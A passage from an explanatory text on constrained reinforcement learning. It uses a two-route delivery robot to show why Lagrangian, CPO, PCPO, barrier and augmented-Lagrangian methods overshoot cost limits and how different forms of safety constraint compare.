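Liu, Halev and Liu's phrase "more complex" is therefore too strong for small tasks with known transition probabilities, where the constraint adds one line to a linear programme. It is also too strong for learning in finite tasks where the designer can tolerate slightly exceeding the limit, at least in terms of the number of episodes needed. It is accurate when the policy must be deterministic or must stay within a tight limit.

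## Why constrained algorithms still overshoot the limit

To keep a policy's expected cost within a limit, a learning method must estimate that cost and use the estimate in its updates. Most constrained algorithms adjust a Lagrange multiplier during training, while others restrict each update or penalise policies that come close to the limit. All of these methods can still produce policies that exceed the limit.

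### Adjusting the multiplier during training

The Lagrangian combines reward, cost and limit:

L(π, λ) = J_R(π) − λ(J_C(π) − d), with λ ≥ 0

The algorithm looks for the policy that maximises L and the multiplier that minimises it, by alternating two updates:

1. It improves the policy for the current λ, using r − λc as the reward.
2. It estimates the new policy's cost and changes λ to max(0, λ + η(J_C − d)), where η is a step size.

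The multiplier therefore rises while the policy is over the limit and falls while it is under. The survey by Liu and colleagues gives the condition as λ ≤ 0, which must be a slip, since a negative multiplier would reward the agent for exceeding the limit. Under that condition, the two-route robot would always take the short route. *Reward Constrained Policy Optimization* (Tessler, Mankowitz and Mannor, 2018) gives the same formula with λ ≥ 0.

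Suppose the robot finds the exact best policy in every round, η is 1 and λ starts at 4.1. As with a fixed weight, the best policy switches from the short route to the long one at λ = 4.

| Round | λ | Best policy | Expected cost | Next λ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.1 | Always long | 0 | 3.9 |
| 2 | 3.9 | Always short | 1 | 4.7 |
| 3 | 4.7 | Always long | 0 | 4.5 |
| 4 | 4.5 | Always long | 0 | 4.3 |
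| 5 | 4.3 | Always long | 0 | 4.1 |

Round 6 is the same as round 1, so the cycle repeats forever. The average cost is 0.2 and the average reward is 6.8, the same as under the best feasible policy, but no single round produces that policy. Stopping training after round 2 gives a robot with five times the allowed cost, and stopping after any other round gives one with a reward of only 6.

The average cost meets the limit because each round adds the cost minus 0.2 to λ, so λ can return to 4.1 only if the cost has averaged 0.2. A smaller step size doesn't stop the cycle. If η = 0.1 and λ starts at 4.01, λ stays between 3.99 and 4.07, but the robot still takes the short route in one round out of five.

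The cycle happens because the correct multiplier makes the two routes equally good. If the robot also had a middle route with a reward of 7 and a cost of 0.2, that route would be the single best choice at λ = 4.1. Its cost equals the limit, so λ would stop changing and training would end with the right policy.

### When the multiplier lags behind the policy

In practice, an algorithm rarely finds the best policy before it changes the multiplier λ. It usually takes a gradient step on the policy, then one on λ. For the robot, the policy gradient is (4 − λ)p(1 − p).

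Suppose the steps are very small, θ and λ have the same step size, and the robot starts at p = 0.10 with λ = 0. The multiplier stays at 0 until p reaches the limit, and then the two go round a loop:

| Point in the loop | Probability of short route | λ |
|---|---|---|
| Policy reaches the limit | 0.20 | 0 |
| Highest cost | 0.90 | 4 |
| Policy is back at the limit | 0.20 | 8 |
| Lowest cost | 0.02 | 4 |

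The cost keeps rising until λ reaches 4, when the robot takes the short route nine times out of ten. The multiplier keeps rising after that because the policy is still over the limit, and it reaches twice the correct value. Over a full loop the cost again averages 0.2.

A slower multiplier causes a larger overshoot. The peak of p is 0.99 when λ moves at a tenth of the speed and 0.49 when it moves at ten times the speed.

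Achiam and colleagues saw this lag when they trained a simulated four-legged robot to run in a circle without leaving a safe area. With a multiplier of this kind, the cost stayed close to the limit until the robot learned to run, at around iteration 350. Running required a much larger multiplier, and the updates couldn't raise it quickly enough. For a simpler agent, they also tried starting the multiplier at 1,000, which kept the cost within the limit but could substantially reduce the return.

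Convergence proofs, however, usually require the multiplier λ to change slowly. Tessler and colleagues' algorithm, RCPO, uses three learning rates. The critic, which estimates the value of r − λc, learns fastest, the policy learns more slowly, and the multiplier learns slowest. All the step sizes shrink during training, and the multiplier's shrinks faster than the policy's, so the policy has in effect settled before λ changes. This is called two-timescale learning, after the timescales of the policy and the multiplier.

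Tessler and colleagues prove that RCPO converges to a feasible policy under certain assumptions. One is that any policy whose cost can't be lowered by a small change is feasible, since otherwise the algorithm could get stuck above the limit. The theorem doesn't guarantee that the final policy is the best feasible one.

Proofs of this type normally also require the best policy to change smoothly with λ. The robot's best policy jumps from one route to the other at λ = 4, so updating the multiplier more slowly brings the robot's training closer to the five-round cycle above.

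A real training run also stops after a finite time. Tessler and colleagues trained six simulated robots with a limit of 25% on average motor torque. The final policies used between 15.2% and 26.7%, and three of the six slightly exceeded the limit.

### The monitoring problem

The monitoring task of Calvo-Fullana and colleagues, with its minimum of a third of the time in each of two regions, also defeats multipliers that change. Give each step in the central area a reward of 1, each step in region 1 a reward of λ₁ and each step in region 2 a reward of λ₂. The best behaviour is then:

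| Weights | Best behaviour | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Both below 1 | Return to the centre whenever possible | Half the time in the centre |
| λ₁ above 1 and above λ₂ | Stay in region 1 | Region 2 neglected |
| λ₂ above 1 and above λ₁ | Stay in region 2 | Region 1 neglected |
| Both exactly 1 | Every policy ties | Anything |

In the first row, the two regions share the remaining half of the time. Even an equal split gives each only a quarter, less than the required third. The last row shows a tie like the robot's at λ = 4.

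Calvo-Fullana and colleagues ran the usual alternating gradient updates on this task for 400,000 rollouts of ten steps each. The multipliers rose and fell, and the policy in region 1 switched between leaving at once and staying. The agent met its requirements on average over the whole run, but the policies it switched between did not meet them individually.

Late in the run, λ₁ rose above 1 at about rollout 382,000, but the policy didn't switch until about rollout 390,000 because the algorithm had to relearn how to behave under the new weights. During this lag, the agent spent too little time in region 1, which pushed λ₁ up further.

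Their remedy is to give the policy the multipliers as an extra input. During training, the algorithm draws states and multipliers at random and rewards the agent according to the multipliers drawn. This is an ordinary reinforcement learning problem with a larger state, so any standard method can be used to solve it. The agent learns a single policy for all values of the multipliers λ.

After training, the agent starts with λ = 0 and keeps updating it from its own experience. It no longer has to relearn anything when λ changes. In a run of 1,000 rollouts, λ₁ passed 1 at rollout 989 and the policy switched in the same rollout.

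The two-route robot would learn to take the short route when λ is below 4 and the long route when λ is above 4. Once in use, it would repeat the five-round cycle, crossing once every five episodes. The multiplier records past crossings, so the robot can meet its limit without choosing at random.

Calvo-Fullana and colleagues prove that if some policy satisfies the constraints with some margin and the agent's estimates are unbiased, the long-run averages satisfy the constraints with probability one. The average reward is also within ηB²/2 of the best possible, where B is the largest difference between a single signal and its required level. For the robot, B is 0.8, so with η = 1 the loss in average reward is at most 0.32, and in the cycle above it is 0.

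A guarantee about the long run allows violations at the start. If λ starts at 0 and the step size η is 1, the robot takes the short route in each of its first five episodes, because λ rises by only 0.8 each time. With η = 0.1, it takes the short route in each of the first 50. The total excess can reach about five crossings in the first case and 41 in the second, however long the robot runs. A smaller step size gives a better guarantee for reward but allows more early violations.

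The agent also has to measure its cost for as long as it operates. This is easy if a sensor counts crossings, but harder if people had to label the costs during training.

In a larger test, an agent had to spend at least 20%, 15%, 10% and 5% of its time in four regions. It met all four requirements in each of 100 runs of 200,000 steps. The task had no other reward to maximise, so the test didn't measure how much reward the method gives up.

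The designer can instead store the policies from training and pick one at random at the start of each episode. With the policies from its five rounds, the robot takes the short route one time in five on average, which is the best feasible policy. The algorithm in *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity for Online Constrained MDPs* returns a mixture of this kind.

Storing thousands of policies is impractical with large neural networks, and averaging their parameters doesn't produce the same behaviour as choosing among them at random. Suppose four of the robot's policies have θ = −4 and one has θ = 4. If the robot picks one of the five at random, it takes the short route 21% of the time. If it uses their average parameter, −2.4, it takes that route only 8% of the time.

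### Constraining each update

Constrained Policy Optimization, or CPO, doesn't carry a multiplier over from one update to the next. It solves a small constrained problem at each update and calculates a new multiplier from scratch. Achiam and colleagues describe the following steps:

1. Run the current policy and estimate its cost and the gradients of reward and cost.
2. Approximate the cost of nearby policies with a straight line, that is, the current cost plus the cost gradient times the change in parameters.
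3. Find the change that raises estimated reward most while keeping the approximate cost within the limit and the policy within a trust region of size δ.
4. Check the result against a more accurate estimate, and shorten the step until it passes.

Sometimes the current policy is so far over the limit that no policy in the trust region satisfies the approximate constraint. CPO then makes a recovery step, which ignores reward and lowers the cost as far as the trust region allows. If the robot starts at p = 0.5 with δ = 0.01, it needs four recovery steps to reach p = 0.24, where an ordinary update becomes possible, and it exceeds the limit throughout those steps.

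CPO can also go from a feasible policy to an infeasible one. Even the more accurate estimate in step 4 relies on the states that the old policy visited, and the new policy may visit others. For example, the robot that turns off the main road and then decides at the gate has an expected cost of p₁p₂. If both probabilities are 0.4, the cost is 0.16. Raising either one alone to 0.45 adds 0.02, so CPO predicts a cost of 0.2 if both rise to 0.45. The actual cost is 0.45 × 0.45 = 0.2025, because the robot reaches the gate more often and also enters more often once there.

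This error is the product of the two changes, so halving the step size cuts the error to a quarter. The trust region therefore helps CPO stay near the limit. TRPO has no cost constraint, so its trust region only delayed the point at which the robot exceeded the limit.

Achiam and colleagues prove that after an update from a feasible policy, the cost exceeds the limit by at most

√(2δ) γε/(1 − γ)²

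where ε is the largest average cost advantage (in absolute value) that the new policy has in any state. With δ = 0.01 and γ = 0.99, this is about 1,400ε. If the cost is at most 1 per step, the discounted total can't exceed 100 under any policy, so the guarantee is empty once ε reaches about 0.07. The formula does show that the worst case improves as δ shrinks, but it can't tell a designer that a particular policy is safe.

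The bound also assumes exact estimates. Suppose the robot's true p is 0.24 and CPO measures the cost over 100 episodes. In about a fifth of such samples, the robot crosses 20 times or fewer, and the policy appears feasible.

Achiam and colleagues allow for both kinds of error by constraining a deliberately inflated cost. They add the probability that the agent will soon enter an unsafe state, as predicted by a model that learns alongside the policy. In their experiments, the added term removed almost all of the remaining excess over the limit.

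### Projecting the policy back

*Projection-Based Constrained Policy Optimization* (Yang, Narasimhan and colleagues, 2020) introduces PCPO, an algorithm that splits each update in two. PCPO first takes an ordinary TRPO step to raise reward, ignoring the constraint. If the resulting policy violates the constraint, PCPO then moves to the nearest policy that satisfies it. According to *CSPO* (2026), this update is simpler than CPO's but enforces feasibility only after the reward step.

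PCPO also replaces the true cost with a straight line, and it has no final check that could shorten the step. For the robot, with δ = 0.01 and exact gradients, the updates are:

| Update | p before | p after reward step | p after projection |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.100 | 0.151 | 0.151 |
| 2 | 0.151 | 0.209 | 0.207 |
| 3 | 0.207 | 0.270 | 0.2001 |

The second projection should bring the robot back to 0.2 but leaves it at 0.207. The true cost curves upwards as θ increases, so the straight line underestimates it. The third update starts much closer to the limit, where the line is more accurate, and almost removes the excess.

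PCPO recovers faster than CPO from a start that violates the constraint because its projection can leave the trust region. From p = 0.5, a single update takes the robot to p = 0.23. But the linear approximation of the constraint is less accurate over such a large step, so the robot is still over the limit.

Yang and colleagues prove the same bound as CPO's for updates that start from a feasible policy. If the starting policy is infeasible, δ in the formula increases by an amount proportional to the square of its excess over the limit, so the guarantee weakens as the excess grows. At p = 0.5, δ rises from 0.01 to 0.19, which makes the worst-case violation more than four times as large for the same ε and γ.

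When there are several constraints, PCPO can project onto each in turn. Liu and colleagues consider that both CPO and PCPO require a lot of computation, because each update must approximate how sensitive the policy's action probabilities are to all of its parameters.

### Barriers near the limit

Interior-point Policy Optimization, or IPO, needs only ordinary gradients. *IPO* (2019) adds a logarithmic barrier to PPO's clipped objective. In terms of expected reward and cost, the method maximises

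J_R + (1/t) log(d − J_C)

where t is a number that the designer chooses. The logarithm falls towards minus infinity as the cost approaches the limit, so the penalty grows without bound before the policy gets there. A larger t keeps the penalty small until the policy is closer to the limit.

For the robot, the best policy under this objective is p = 0.2 − 1/(4t). With t = 20, p is 0.1875 and the reward is 6.75. With t = 50, p is 0.195 and the reward is 6.78. Unlike a fixed penalty weight, the barrier can hold the robot at a random policy just inside the limit, because its slope changes with the policy's cost and equals 4, the correct multiplier, at this value of p.

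The logarithm of a negative number is undefined, so a robot that starts at p = 0.5 can't use the method. Liu and colleagues call the need for a feasible starting policy a drawback. They also describe IPO's settings as easy to tune, although two of them developed IPO.

A policy that starts feasible can still become infeasible. With t = 50 and a step size of 1, one gradient step takes the robot from p = 0.15 to p = 0.218. At p = 0.15 the barrier reduces the gradient by only a tenth, so the step skips the region where the penalty would have stopped the robot.

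Sampling error can make the logarithm undefined even at the best policy. With t = 20, the robot should stay at p = 0.1875, but about 40% of samples of 100 episodes would contain 20 or more crossings, which puts the estimated cost at or above the limit. A smaller t leaves a wider margin but gives up more reward.

### Stabilising the multiplier

*Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports that Lagrangian methods remain the most widely used. Much recent work tries to stop their oscillations. The ordinary update reacts only to the accumulated excess. One approach, borrowed from control engineering, uses a PID (proportional-integral-derivative) controller, which also reacts to the current excess and to how fast it is changing.

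The robot's endless loop stops if the penalty also reacts to the current excess. Suppose the penalty is λ + K(p − 0.2) for some positive K, where λ still follows the ordinary update. The penalty then rises as soon as p exceeds 0.2, before λ responds. This damps the oscillation, and with small steps the robot settles at p = 0.2 and λ = 4.

Results on larger tasks are less clear. Zhang and colleagues object that PID control adds settings to tune, has no theoretical guarantee and often does no better than the ordinary update. *Predictive Lagrangian Optimization for Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2025) replaces the PID controller with model predictive control, which chooses each adjustment by predicting its effects several steps ahead. In its experiments, this enlarged the feasible region by up to 7.2% compared with PID, at a similar average reward.

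Another approach adds a quadratic penalty to the Lagrangian. While the constraint is active, the policy maximises

J_R − λ(J_C − d) − (ρ/2)(J_C − d)²

where ρ sets the strength of the new term, and the multiplier then changes by ρ(J_C − d). With ρ = 5 and λ = 4.1, the robot's best policy is no longer to always take the long route. It is p = 0.18, which is 0.02 below the limit. The multiplier falls by 5 × 0.02 = 0.1 to exactly 4, and in the next round the best policy is p = 0.2. The robot solves its problem in two rounds instead of cycling forever.

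At λ = 4, the quadratic term breaks the tie between otherwise equally good policies in favour of the one whose cost equals the limit.

Zhang and colleagues use the quadratic term for a harder problem, in which the constraint must hold separately from every starting state. Each state then needs its own multiplier. They argue that a single multiplier for all states tends to make a policy too cautious in safe states and still unsafe in dangerous ones. A continuous task has infinitely many states, so a neural network takes a state as input and outputs that state's multiplier.

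An earlier method, FAC (feasible actor-critic), trained such a network by gradient ascent, and its training oscillated noticeably. Zhang and colleagues give two reasons why a network makes the usual lag worse:

- A higher multiplier for a dangerous state also raises the multipliers of similar states nearby, even if they are safe.
- When the policy stops visiting a dangerous state, the network can forget that the state needs a high multiplier.

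A gradient step on the network's weights also changes the multipliers by the wrong amounts. Suppose a multiplier is the square of a single weight. A small gradient step then changes the multiplier in proportion to its current value, so for the same violation, a multiplier of 0.01 rises 100 times more slowly than a multiplier of 1. A state that has only just become dangerous still has a small multiplier, so it would get almost no extra penalty.

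The ALaM method therefore calculates the value each multiplier should have after the update, max(0, λ(x) + ρF(x)), where F(x) is the expected future cost from state x. It then trains the network to reproduce these values, as in supervised learning. To avoid underestimating the cost, it uses the higher of two cost critics' estimates. Whenever violations remain too large, it raises ρ by 1%, up to a maximum value of 5.

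In eight simulated tasks, ALaM oscillated less than the tested version of FAC. Replacing the supervised targets with gradient ascent for the network, while keeping the quadratic term, increased the oscillations again, so the targets account for part of the improvement. The multipliers also made physical sense, rising with the agent's speed around an obstacle, since a faster agent needs more distance to brake.

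Zhang and colleagues prove that ALaM's multipliers converge and that any policy the training settles on is optimal. But their proof assumes that reward is concave and cost convex in the policy, which is generally false for a CMDP, as in the example of the robot with two decisions. They acknowledge that the usual workaround, rewriting the problem in terms of occupancy measures, is difficult to extend to a separate constraint for every state. The proof also assumes that the networks represent the policy and multipliers exactly. In the experiments, they relaxed the limit on F(x) from 0 to 0.1 to prevent overly cautious policies, so even a policy that met the relaxed limit could sometimes enter an unsafe state.

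## How constraints differ in kind

The second difficulty that Liu and colleagues name is that constraints are diverse. So far the two-route robot has had a limit on its expected cost. Its designer could instead limit how often it crosses the restricted area, limit the cost of its worst episodes, or forbid crossings altogether. Each choice leads to a different best policy, and some choices rule out most of the algorithms described so far.

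### The main forms

The cost at step t is cₜ, and an episode has T steps. The total cost of an episode is C = c₀ + γc₁ + γ²c₂ + …, so the expected cost J_C is E[C]. P stands for probability.

| Form | Formula |
|---|---|
| Expected total cost | E[C] ≤ d |
| Average cost per step | E[(sum of all cₜ)/T] ≤ d |
| Probability of exceeding a limit | P(C > d) ≤ ε |
| Tail risk | CVaR(C) ≤ d |
| Expected cost at every step | E[cₜ] ≤ dₜ for every t |
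| Certain limit on the total | P(C ≤ d) = 1 |
| Certain limit at every step | P(cₜ ≤ dₜ) = 1 for every t |

Liu and colleagues call a constraint cumulative if it concerns a sum or mean over time, and instantaneous if every step must satisfy it. Wachi, Shen and Sui (2024), in *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, list seven formulations and stress a different division, between constraints on averages and constraints that must hold with probability one. They leave out average cost and CVaR but add two forms for tasks with unsafe states, one limiting the expected number of visits to those states and the other limiting the probability of ever entering one. They also distinguish fixed limits from those that change over time, as a speed limit does along a road.

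A limit on average cost per step is easier to meet in long episodes. An agent that incurs a cost of 1 on two of its 10 steps has an average of 0.2. It can halve that to 0.1 by taking 20 steps over the same task, even if it still incurs both costs.

CVaR, or conditional value at risk, is the mean cost in the worst episodes, for instance the worst tenth. *Safe Langevin Soft Actor Critic* (2026) describes it as a replacement for expected cost that takes account of rare, extreme events. The formula, as Sootla, Cowen-Rivers and colleagues (2022) use it in *Sauté RL*, is

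CVaR(C) = the minimum over ν of ν + E[max(0, C − ν)]/(1 − α)

where α = 0.9 gives the worst tenth. If the robot takes the short route with probability 0.2, the expression equals 2 − ν for any ν between 0 and 1. It is smallest at ν = 1, so the CVaR is 1. Crossings happen in a fifth of episodes, so the worst tenth consists entirely of crossings.

The robot's best policy under the expected limit fails three other requirements that a designer might think of as similar:

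| Requirement | Result when p = 0.2 | Met? | Largest p allowed | Reward at that p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected cost at most 0.2 | 0.2 | Yes | 0.2 | 6.8 |
| At most 10% of episodes with any cost | 20% | No | 0.1 | 6.4 |
| Mean cost at most 0.2 in the worst tenth of episodes | 1 | No | 0.02 | 6.08 |
| Never any cost | Broken in one episode in five | No | 0 | 6 |

These requirements can't simply be ranked from lenient to strict. Suppose the robot always takes a middle route with a cost of 0.2. Its expected cost is again 0.2, and so is its mean cost in the worst tenth of episodes. But every episode now has some cost, so the robot fails the 10% requirement by a much wider margin than before.

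Some constraints don't limit a cost. Wachi and colleagues mention limits on the variance of the return, which are useful in finance, and a requirement that the agent always be able to get back to a safe starting state. Other researchers write constraints in formal logic or ordinary language.

### Explicit and implicit constraints

Instantaneous constraints also differ in whether the agent can check them before it acts. Liu and colleagues call a constraint explicit if a formula can show in advance whether an action satisfies it. For example, a program that assigns jobs to computers can add up the jobs' storage requirements and compare the total with the available capacity. A constraint is implicit if it has no accurate formula. A limit on message delay in a busy network is implicit because nobody can calculate the delay exactly, so the agent has to learn from experience how its actions affect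 it.

For explicit constraints, the designer can add a safety layer after the policy network. The layer replaces the policy's proposed action with the nearest action that satisfies the constraint. If the action divides a resource, the shares have to add up to 1, and a softmax function can guarantee this. It raises e to the power of each output and divides each result by the sum of the results, so outputs of 2, 1 and 0 become shares of 67%, 24% and 9%.

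A safety layer can work with implicit constraints too, but a second neural network must predict the cost of each action, and the layer is only as reliable as those predictions. Correcting actions can also interfere with learning. Liu and colleagues warn that these corrections may bias the policy gradient when the policy draws its actions from a normal distribution, a standard choice for continuous actions.

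Whether a constraint is explicit depends on what the agent knows. If a robot has a map of a restricted area, the constraint against entering it is explicit, because the robot can check each route before taking it. The same constraint is implicit for a robot that learns it has entered the area only when it receives a fine.

In *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Preference-based Constraint Inference*, the agent must learn both the cost function and the limit. The learned constraint only has to be functionally equivalent to the true one, so its numbers can differ. For example, doubling both the limit and every cost leaves the same policies feasible.

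### Which forms follow a Bellman recursion

A cost critic learns the cost of a long episode one step at a time, by adding the immediate cost to the discounted average of the expected costs from the next states. For a limit that must hold with certainty, McMahan uses a similar recursion but replaces the average with the maximum over every next state that could occur.

Suppose an action has an immediate cost of 0.1. With probability 0.1 it leads to a state with a further cost of 1, and otherwise to a state with no further cost. Ignoring discounting, the expected total cost is 0.1 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.2, and the maximum is 0.1 + 1 = 1.1. If the limit is 0.5, the action satisfies a constraint on expected cost but violates one that must hold with certainty.

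The probability of exceeding a limit has no such recursion over the original states. Suppose a robot is allowed to cross once per episode, and from its current position it will cross with probability 0.3. Its probability of exceeding the limit is 0 if it hasn't crossed yet and 0.3 if it has. No single value for this position is right in both cases, so a cost critic whose only input is the position can't learn the probability.

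Adding the cost so far to the state solves this. The designer can then assign a new cost of 1 at the end of any episode whose total cost exceeded the limit, and 0 otherwise. The expected value of this new cost equals the probability of exceeding the limit, so the problem becomes an ordinary CMDP. According to Liu and colleagues, *Probabilistic Goal Markov Decision Processes* (Xu and Mannor, 2011) uses a conversion of this kind, which works for small, finite tasks but doesn't scale well.

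The problem scales badly because there can be so many possible totals. If an agent can incur or avoid costs of 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on over 30 steps, it can reach more than a billion different totals, and each may call for a different decision. Xu and Mannor prove that the problem is NP-hard, but also give a pseudo-polynomial algorithm, one whose running time is manageable when the numbers involved are small. With whole-number costs and a limit of 100, the agent needs to distinguish only 102 cases: the totals from 0 to 100, and anything higher.

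CVaR similarly requires tracking the total cost so far. For a fixed ν, the formula limits the expected excess of the total over ν, and whether the next cost adds to this excess depends on the running total. The algorithm must also search for the right ν. According to Sootla and colleagues, an earlier method for CVaR added a related quantity to the state and still needed a Lagrange multiplier.

Many constrained algorithms therefore handle only some of the constraint types in the table. Liu and colleagues point out that CPO supports only constraints on discounted sums, which follow the usual Bellman recursion. A designer who wants to limit the probability of a high-cost episode can't do so just by changing a number in CPO.

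### Two deliveries and one allowed crossing

The difference between forms of constraint is clearest when the robot makes more than one decision. Suppose it makes two deliveries per episode, with the same two routes as before available for each. The two junctions look identical, so the robot can't tell which delivery it is on. It may cross the restricted area at most once per episode, and this limit must hold with certainty.

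If the robot chooses based only on what it sees at the junction, it must cross with the same probability p both times. The probability of crossing twice is p², which must be 0, so p must be 0. The robot therefore takes the long route twice and earns 12, without using the crossing it is allowed.

If the robot also receives its remaining budget as an input, it takes the short route when the budget is 1 and the long route when it is 0. It crosses exactly once and earns 10 + 6 = 16.

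If the limit were one crossing on average, the robot could earn the same average of 16 without this extra input by tossing a coin at each junction. But it would then cross twice in a quarter of episodes and not at all in another quarter.

A delivery counter would also be enough here, since the robot could take the short route on the first delivery and the long route on the second. A counter is no longer enough when costs are random. Suppose the restricted area is in use half the time, and crossing it costs 1 when it is in use and nothing otherwise. The robot learns whether the area is in use only as it crosses, and its total cost may not exceed 1.

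| What the robot knows at the junction | Best policy | Expected reward |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing extra | Long route twice | 12 |
| Which delivery it is on | Short, then long | 16 |
| Its remaining budget | Short, then short again if the first crossing cost nothing | 18 |

Sauté RL, whose name stands for "safety augmented", is a general method for adding this information. Sootla and colleagues make two changes to the environment:

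1. They add the remaining budget z to the state. It starts at the limit d, and after each step with cost c it becomes (z − c)/γ.
2. They replace the ordinary reward with a large penalty whenever z is below 0.

When costs are discounted, dividing by γ keeps z in the same units as the next step's cost. If γ is 0.9, the limit is 1 and the first step has a cost of 0.1, then 0.9 of the limit remains. A cost of 1 at the next step would be discounted to 0.9, so the agent could still incur it without exceeding the limit, and z is therefore (1 − 0.1)/0.9 = 1.

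The result is an ordinary MDP with a larger state. Sootla and colleagues prove that, under mild assumptions, its optimal values satisfy a Bellman equation and its optimal policy depends on the original state and z. With an infinite penalty, any optimal policy that avoids the penalty also solves the problem in which the limit must hold with certainty. In practice the penalty has to be finite, so the method only approximates that problem, and very large penalties caused numerical trouble.

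Because only the environment changes, the designer can keep PPO, TRPO or another standard algorithm. The agent can also learn to work under many different limits in a single training run. Sootla and colleagues trained policies with starting values of z drawn from 5 to 100, then used them with different limits without retraining.

One of their experiments matches the two-delivery example. In a double-pendulum balancing task, they kept the penalty but removed z from the state. The policy then incurred much less cost than the limit allowed and performed the task much worse, which they describe as the policy hedging its bets. On a simpler pendulum task, removing z did little harm. Every episode started from nearly the same position, so the remaining budget at each point was similar across episodes, and the policy lost little without z as an input.

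A limit on average cost can allow bad episodes even in a deterministic environment, as the double pendulum also showed. CPO and a Lagrangian version of TRPO met the limit on average by favouring the task from some starting positions and safety from others. On other tasks, Sootla and colleagues tried using CVaR to approximate a limit that must hold with certainty, but a significant number of episodes could still exceed the limit.

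With this method, each additional constraint adds another variable to the state, which can slow learning, and Sootla and colleagues didn't test tasks with several constraints. A cumulative cost can also take infinitely many values. *Anytime-Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2023), which requires the cumulative cost to stay within its limit at every moment, reduces this problem by including only the values that an agent could reach without breaking the constraint.

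If costs can't be negative, keeping the running total within its limit at every moment is the same as keeping the final total within it. This doesn't hold for a battery that recharges, because recharging counts as a negative cost. A robot that uses 120% of its battery's capacity and then regains 40% has a final total of 80%, but it would have run out of power on the way.

### Converting one form into another

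Wachi and colleagues use the remaining budget to relate the forms of constraint. If costs are never negative, the total stays within its limit exactly when no single cost exceeds the budget remaining at that step. In the two-delivery task, the remaining budget is 1 at the first junction, so one crossing, which costs 1, is acceptable, but it leaves a budget of 0 and rules out another. A limit on the total that must hold with certainty can therefore be rewritten as a limit that must hold with certainty at every step, and an algorithm for the step-by-step form can solve both.

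Under a strict definition, one form of constraint transforms into another if, for every constraint of the original form, some constraint of the new form allows exactly the same policies. A conservative approximation may allow fewer policies, but never one that violates the original constraint.

Their argument that a limit on expected total cost can become a limit on expected cost at every step is less convincing. The limit at each step is the expected remaining budget, which depends on the policy. Suppose the robot can tell its two deliveries apart and takes the short route with probabilities p₁ and p₂. If the expected number of crossings can be at most one, then p₁ + p₂ ≤ 1, so p₂ can be at most 1 − p₁. No fixed pair of limits allows exactly the same policies. Limits of 0.5 and 0.5 forbid taking the short route first and the long route second, although the original constraint allows it.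 Limits of 1 and 1 allow an expected total of two crossings, which exceeds the original limit.

The conversion can still be useful if the algorithm estimates the moving limit as it learns. Liu and colleagues estimate it with a backward value function, which estimates the expected cost the agent has incurred in reaching the current state.

Wachi and colleagues offer only a conservative approximation for the probability of ever entering an unsafe state. It rests on the inequality

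P(the agent enters an unsafe state at least once) ≤ E[number of steps in unsafe states]

The probability that an episode is unsafe can't exceed the expected number of unsafe steps per episode, because every unsafe episode contains at least one unsafe step. A designer who wants that probability to be at most 10% can therefore limit the expected number of unsafe steps to 0.1, using any algorithm that constrains expected costs.

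This guarantee can reduce the reward the robot earns. Suppose the short route keeps the robot in the restricted area for five steps. With a direct limit of 10% on the probability, the robot can take the short route in a tenth of episodes and earn 6.4 on average. With the converted limit, 5p can't exceed 0.1, so p is at most 0.02 and the robot earns 6.08 on average. It gives up four fifths of its allowed crossings because each one is counted five times, once per step. If the crossing took only one step, both sides of the inequality would be equal and the robot would lose no reward.

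The designer can avoid the loss by penalising only the first unsafe step in each episode. The state then needs just one extra yes-or-no value to record whether the agent has already been in the area. Limiting the probability of any unsafe visit is therefore much easier than limiting the probability that a total exceeds some positive amount, which may require the agent to keep track of billions of totals.

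Discounting weakens the conversion further, because an unsafe step late in the episode counts for less. *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) analyses a version in which every step receives a credit of δ/(T + 1), where δ is the allowed probability of a violation and steps run from 0 to T. Each unsafe step adds a cost of 1, and the expected total cost may not exceed the total credit. Without discounting, this keeps the probability of a violation at or below δ.

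With 100 steps, γ = 0.99 and δ = 10%, the same credit guarantees only that the probability is at most about 17%. To restore the 10% guarantee, the designer must cut the credit from 0.001 per step to about 0.00058, which makes the constraint stricter for unsafe steps early in the episode. According to the paper, even the corrected constraint is sufficient but not necessary, so it may exclude policies that are safe enough.

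### The argument over zero limits

All these forms of constraint are equivalent when the limit is 0. Costs can't be negative, so if the expected cost is 0, the probability of any cost is 0 and even the worst episodes have no cost. The two-route robot has to take the long route every time under every form. A designer who can accept a limit of 0 doesn't have to choose among them.

Wagner, Kanwar and Ong (2025) argue in *SB-TRPO* that researchers should allow no cost in dangerous tasks. Most work on constrained reinforcement learning allows a positive expected cost, such as the limit of 25 per episode common in Safety-Gymnasium benchmark tasks. If a cost stands for a collision between a robot and a person, they write, no amount of it is meaningfully "acceptable". They also object that a positive limit confuses the requirement with an algorithm setting. Researchers can adjust the limit from task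 to task until training works, so the final number may have little to do with how much harm anyone would accept.

*Safe Score Matching* (2026) similarly argues for a hard limit at every step, partly because the best value for a limit in expectation varies between tasks.

Wagner and colleagues tested the effect of a positive limit by training existing algorithms with limits of 0 and 15. On the easier tasks, the higher limit made the policies much less safe without substantially increasing reward. On the harder tasks, rewards rose modestly and safety clearly fell. This supports their claim that a loose limit can reduce safety for too little extra reward, but the result depends on the tasks. For the two-route robot, raising the limit from 0 to 0.2 increases the reward from 6 to 6.8, and whether that justifies 200 crossings in 1,000 episodes depends on the consequences of a crossing.

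A limit of 0 also creates problems for existing algorithms. The measured cost can't fall below the limit, so a Lagrange multiplier can rise but never come down. A multiplier that starts too low may leave the policy unsafe for a long time, while one that starts too high stays too high, and the robot might never learn to steer through a narrow gate.

CPO has a different problem, because its recovery steps ignore reward. Wagner and colleagues give an example in which an agent earns a reward by moving to a second state, where one action is safe and another may incur a cost. The best policy moves there and takes the safe action. But CPO can also reduce the cost by moving there less often, and in this example its updates never make the move more likely. If the agent starts by moving half the time, it never earns more than half of the best reward.

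The SB-TRPO algorithm requires each update to achieve only a fraction of the largest cost reduction possible within the trust region. Setting the fraction at 75% leaves the update some freedom to improve reward. An idealised version provably converges to the best zero-cost policy in finite MDPs, if one exists.

A zero-cost policy may not exist. If people can step in front of a moving robot, the only way to rule out a collision may be to keep the robot switched off. Sootla and colleagues, who favour limits that hold with certainty, acknowledge that these can be too restrictive for some applications. When no zero-cost policy exists, Wagner and colleagues' theorem guarantees the lowest achievable cost instead, but a designer would still have to decide whether that cost was acceptable.

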